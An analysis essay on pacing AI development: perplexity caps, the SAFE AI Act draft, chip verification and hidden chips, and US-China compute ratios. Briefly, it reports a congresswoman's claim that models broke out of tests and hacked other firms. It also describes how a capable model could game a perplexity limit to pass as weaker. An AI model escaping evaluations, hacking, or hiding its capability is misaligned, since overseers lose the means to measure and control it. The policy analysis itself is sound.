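loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's abilities come from getting better at predicting the correct word. Pachocki published the company's figures even though competitors could use them to see where it stood.

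A perplexity limit would leave every existing model in use and let developers improve it, because the score covers only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for completing tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Like refabrication, reinforcement learning improves what the limit exempts. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. He argues that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

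Companies could also game the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model might never use the letter Z, so it would predict ordinary text poorly and could pass as a weaker model. They still think a freeze on lower perplexity would be worthwhile alongside other measures.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting until a model reaches a dangerous level to braking only at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also notes that thieves can steal a company's methods before it has built anything dangerous.

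In Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills, and all three would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The sponsors gave their reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), where Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of tests and hacked other firms. She also described an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and did not limit it to new ones. The regulator could order a company to stop running an old model, but could not recall weights that the company had already published.

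| | Existing chips | Existing models | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Declared and monitored, except small groups | Safe uses continue | Training, research and use of chips |
| Aguirre's caps | Kept | Allowed if under the caps | Training and speed of running |
| EU AI Act | Not covered | Two extra years to comply | Conduct of developers |
| Amodei's waiting period | Kept | Free to do AI research | Use of new models in research |
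| OpenAI's capability limits | Kept | Kept | Capability of new models |
| Compute reallocation | Moved to other work | Kept | Research on capabilities |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Kept | Open to an emergency order | Growth of capabilities |

### Checking the declared chips and finding the rest

For most of these proposals, inspectors would have to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owner for the records of the training run that produced them. They could repeat parts of the run to check that the records were genuine and to count the operations.

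Random sampling means that they would not have to examine most of the stock. If a forbidden run uses a fraction f of the declared chips and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If all of the world's 57 million H100-equivalents were declared and somebody used 100,000 of them, less than 0.2 per cent, for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked about 1,700 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that was used. Plutonium offered no such shortcut, because an old bomb carries no record of what its owner plans to do with it. But chips already sold were not built to keep fingerprints of their use. They would need new software that the owner could not tamper with, or a separate monitoring device.

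Researchers are fairly optimistic about verifying declared chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verification for AI would be no harder than problems nuclear arms inspectors had already managed. He wanted governments to start with an incomplete system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, but said that engineers had yet to build or test some of the technology. In a report that year, Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School also judged verification possible but in need of much more research.

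Amodei would rely more on people. His evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. They would probably notice a large secret project on the company's own chips, but they could not see an undeclared data centre in another country.

Hidden chips are harder to deal with. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways to detect secret training or data centres. Outsiders could use satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without the permission of the government being monitored, but inspections and tracking devices would need its cooperation. The paper lists ways a government could evade each method. The six-layer study covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips and leaves smaller hidden groups of chips to other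 methods.

A hidden stock of chips matters more under a stricter agreement. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips in China were about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That share shrinks while production continues, to a little over 1 per cent of a stock of 57 million. A freeze on production would keep the share about the same, because hidden and declared chips would wear out at much the same rate. Someone with all the smuggled chips in one place would need 44 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but only about an hour to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A strict treaty therefore depends much more on finding every large group of chips than a looser one does.

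### The American lead

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though its list covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total. At the end of that year, five American companies owned 71 per cent of all AI chips, so Chinese owners held at most 29 per cent and probably much less. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which makes their real share harder to estimate.

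In April 1959, one of the American leads in plutonium and uranium was above five to one and the other was below it. The American lead in AI models is much smaller, with American companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei's second essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Given the difference between those two leads, China would have more reason to object to a freeze on chips than to a cap on training. A freeze would fix the chip ratio at five to one, while a cap would let both countries train models up to the same limit. If China has 15 per cent of the chips and each country uses a tenth of its own together, China could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about five weeks and the United States in a week. China would lose little by accepting the cap, and the United States would give up the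 larger models that only it could train. But the United States could still run about five times as many copies of the permitted models, which would matter a great deal if AI agents were doing much of the world's research or military planning.

China's official statements suggest that it would object to a chip freeze on the same grounds that the Soviet Union and Pakistan objected to a fissile cutoff. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes technological monopolies. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles. The action plan China published there calls for more data centres and other digital infrastructure, and for help for developing countries. Neither the initiative nor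 the plan proposes a limit on chips.

Chinese leaders take AI's risks seriously, at least in public. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. That October the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be made safely and the public supported it. Neither China nor the United States has superintelligence, so this prohibition would be easier for the weaker country to accept than a freeze on the chips they have now. However, the two scientists' support is weak evidence that the Chinese government would agree to it.

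In September 2026, according to Amodei's second essay, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither country would have to give up compute to use it, but both would get some practice in sharing awkward information.

The American position makes it harder to persuade China to accept a freeze. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and in September he promised that coordinated slowing would not sacrifice the American lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also supports three bills on the supply of chips. A reasonable argument for this is that, if talks fail, a larger lead gives American companies more time to work on safety before they have to worry about being overtaken. But the United States would be asking Beijing to accept a limit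 while still trying to restrict its supply of chips. Herter's case for the cutoff in 1960 had much the same weakness.

### Making unequal starting points acceptable

Negotiators could change the ratio in several ways. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute outside supervision and China has 15:

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both as they are | 75 | 15 | 5:1 |
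| Each moves 10 units to supervised use | 65 | 5 | 13:1 |
| Each moves 40 per cent | 45 | 9 | 5:1 |
| China adds 22.5 units | 75 | 37.5 | 2:1 |
| Only the United States moves chips, 60 units | 15 | 15 | 1:1 |

Equal transfers would make the imbalance worse, as they would have in 1957. Proportional transfers would be easier to arrange than in 1957, because inspectors could count most of the chips, but they would only preserve the American lead. To reduce that lead, the United States would have to transfer a larger share of its chips than China does, and would get nothing obvious in return except China's agreement.

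MIRI's treaty in effect moves almost everything to supervised use, so the ratio would matter less unless the treaty collapsed. If it did, and each country had kept its monitored chips on its own soil, the United States could resume unrestricted training with five times as many chips. Soviet negotiators could have raised the same objection to keeping American fissile material in a guarded store in the United States.

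Unequal caps would let China keep adding chips while the U.S. stock stayed fixed. If China's stock grew by half each year, the ratio of U.S. to Chinese chips would fall from 5:1 to 2:1 in a little over two years and reach equality in about four. The agreement could stop the growth at any ratio in between. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra years to stop making halons, but those countries were not military rivals of the rich ones. American officials would have to accept a competitor gaining on them every month, and they might well prefer no agreement.

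An unequal cap might be easier to accept if it covered only research on AI capabilities. If both countries held this research to 15 per cent of their compute, the United States would have 11.25 units for it and China 2.25. A common ceiling of 2.25 units would make them equal, and the United States could still use its remaining chips to serve customers. It would give up 97 per cent of its possible research compute, compared with China's 85 per cent, but keep most of the commercial value of its chips. However, inspectors would have to tell research from other work, and each government would suspect the other of disguising its research.

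The United States could also let Chinese scientists use a supervised data centre, perhaps for medicine or climate research, without handing over any chips. This would address Chinese complaints about access better than complaints about security, because the owner could switch the data centre off. Users might also worry that the host was reading their data. Washington eased British objections to the cutoff by supplying fissile material, but Britain was an ally willing to depend on American supplies.

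A training cap with a common ceiling looks more acceptable than any of these changes to a chip freeze, because both countries would follow the same rule and the weaker one could reach the limit. China might accept fewer chips if it expected to match American models anyway, as the United States accepted fewer launchers under SALT, but a five-to-one disadvantage would be hard to accept.

### Buying and training before the date

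Any announced limit that exempts existing stock gives owners a reason to acquire more before the limit starts. The SAFE AI Act draft, for example, would limit growth, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At recent rates, the world's stock of AI chips would more than quadruple in that time. Most of that growth would probably happen without the bill, and the shortage of memory chips would keep buyers from speeding it up much.

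A rush to train would be easier, because companies already have the hardware. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could in theory have completed about thirty runs of 10²⁷ operations in 18 months. The incentive to rush would be strongest under MIRI's treaty, because its limit is so low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022, twenty times what the treaty would allow. Whoever trained the last big model before the cutoff date would own something that nobody could lawfully make again, and unlike an exempt coal plant, it would never wear out. Developers would also have an incentive to cut their safety tests short to finish in time.

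Governments could remove some of the incentive to stock up before a limit takes effect by setting a baseline in the past, as they did with the first limits on CFCs. They might exempt only chips bought, or models trained, before the day they announced the talks. Buyers would then know that a late purchase might be wasted. For models, the rule would depend on training records with reliable dates, and companies would have a motive to alter those records.

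### Whether the leader should freeze first

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the United States should slow down without waiting for a treaty. Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he sees a pause mainly as a way to get an agreement.

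A freeze by the leader might slow its rival too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less worth stealing. This could extend a lead of 6 to 12 months, though nobody knows by how much, because China's researchers would still be improving their methods and its chipmakers would still be producing chips.

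In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of progress as the risks become clearer, but complains that nobody has defined this or how to enforce it. His objection to halting is strong against a long pause by one country but weaker against a short one, since a company that stops for two months keeps its chips, its staff and most of its lead.

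Freezing early would suit the United States for the reason the Joint Chiefs gave in 1961. If China's chip industry is going to narrow the gap, Washington can probably get better terms now than later. But Chinese officials can make the same forecast, which would give them a reason to wait. They would be more likely to accept an early offer if the United States gave up part of its lead by letting China close some of the gap.

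Companies outside the leading group would also object to a chip freeze, because it would leave five American firms with most of the hardware and prevent new competitors from buying enough to compete. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it. That charge is fair against a chip freeze but less convincing against a cap on training, because a newcomer could rent enough chips to reach the cap while the leaders had to stop there. But the newcomer would still be shut out if the leaders had trained larger models before the cap and could keep selling them.
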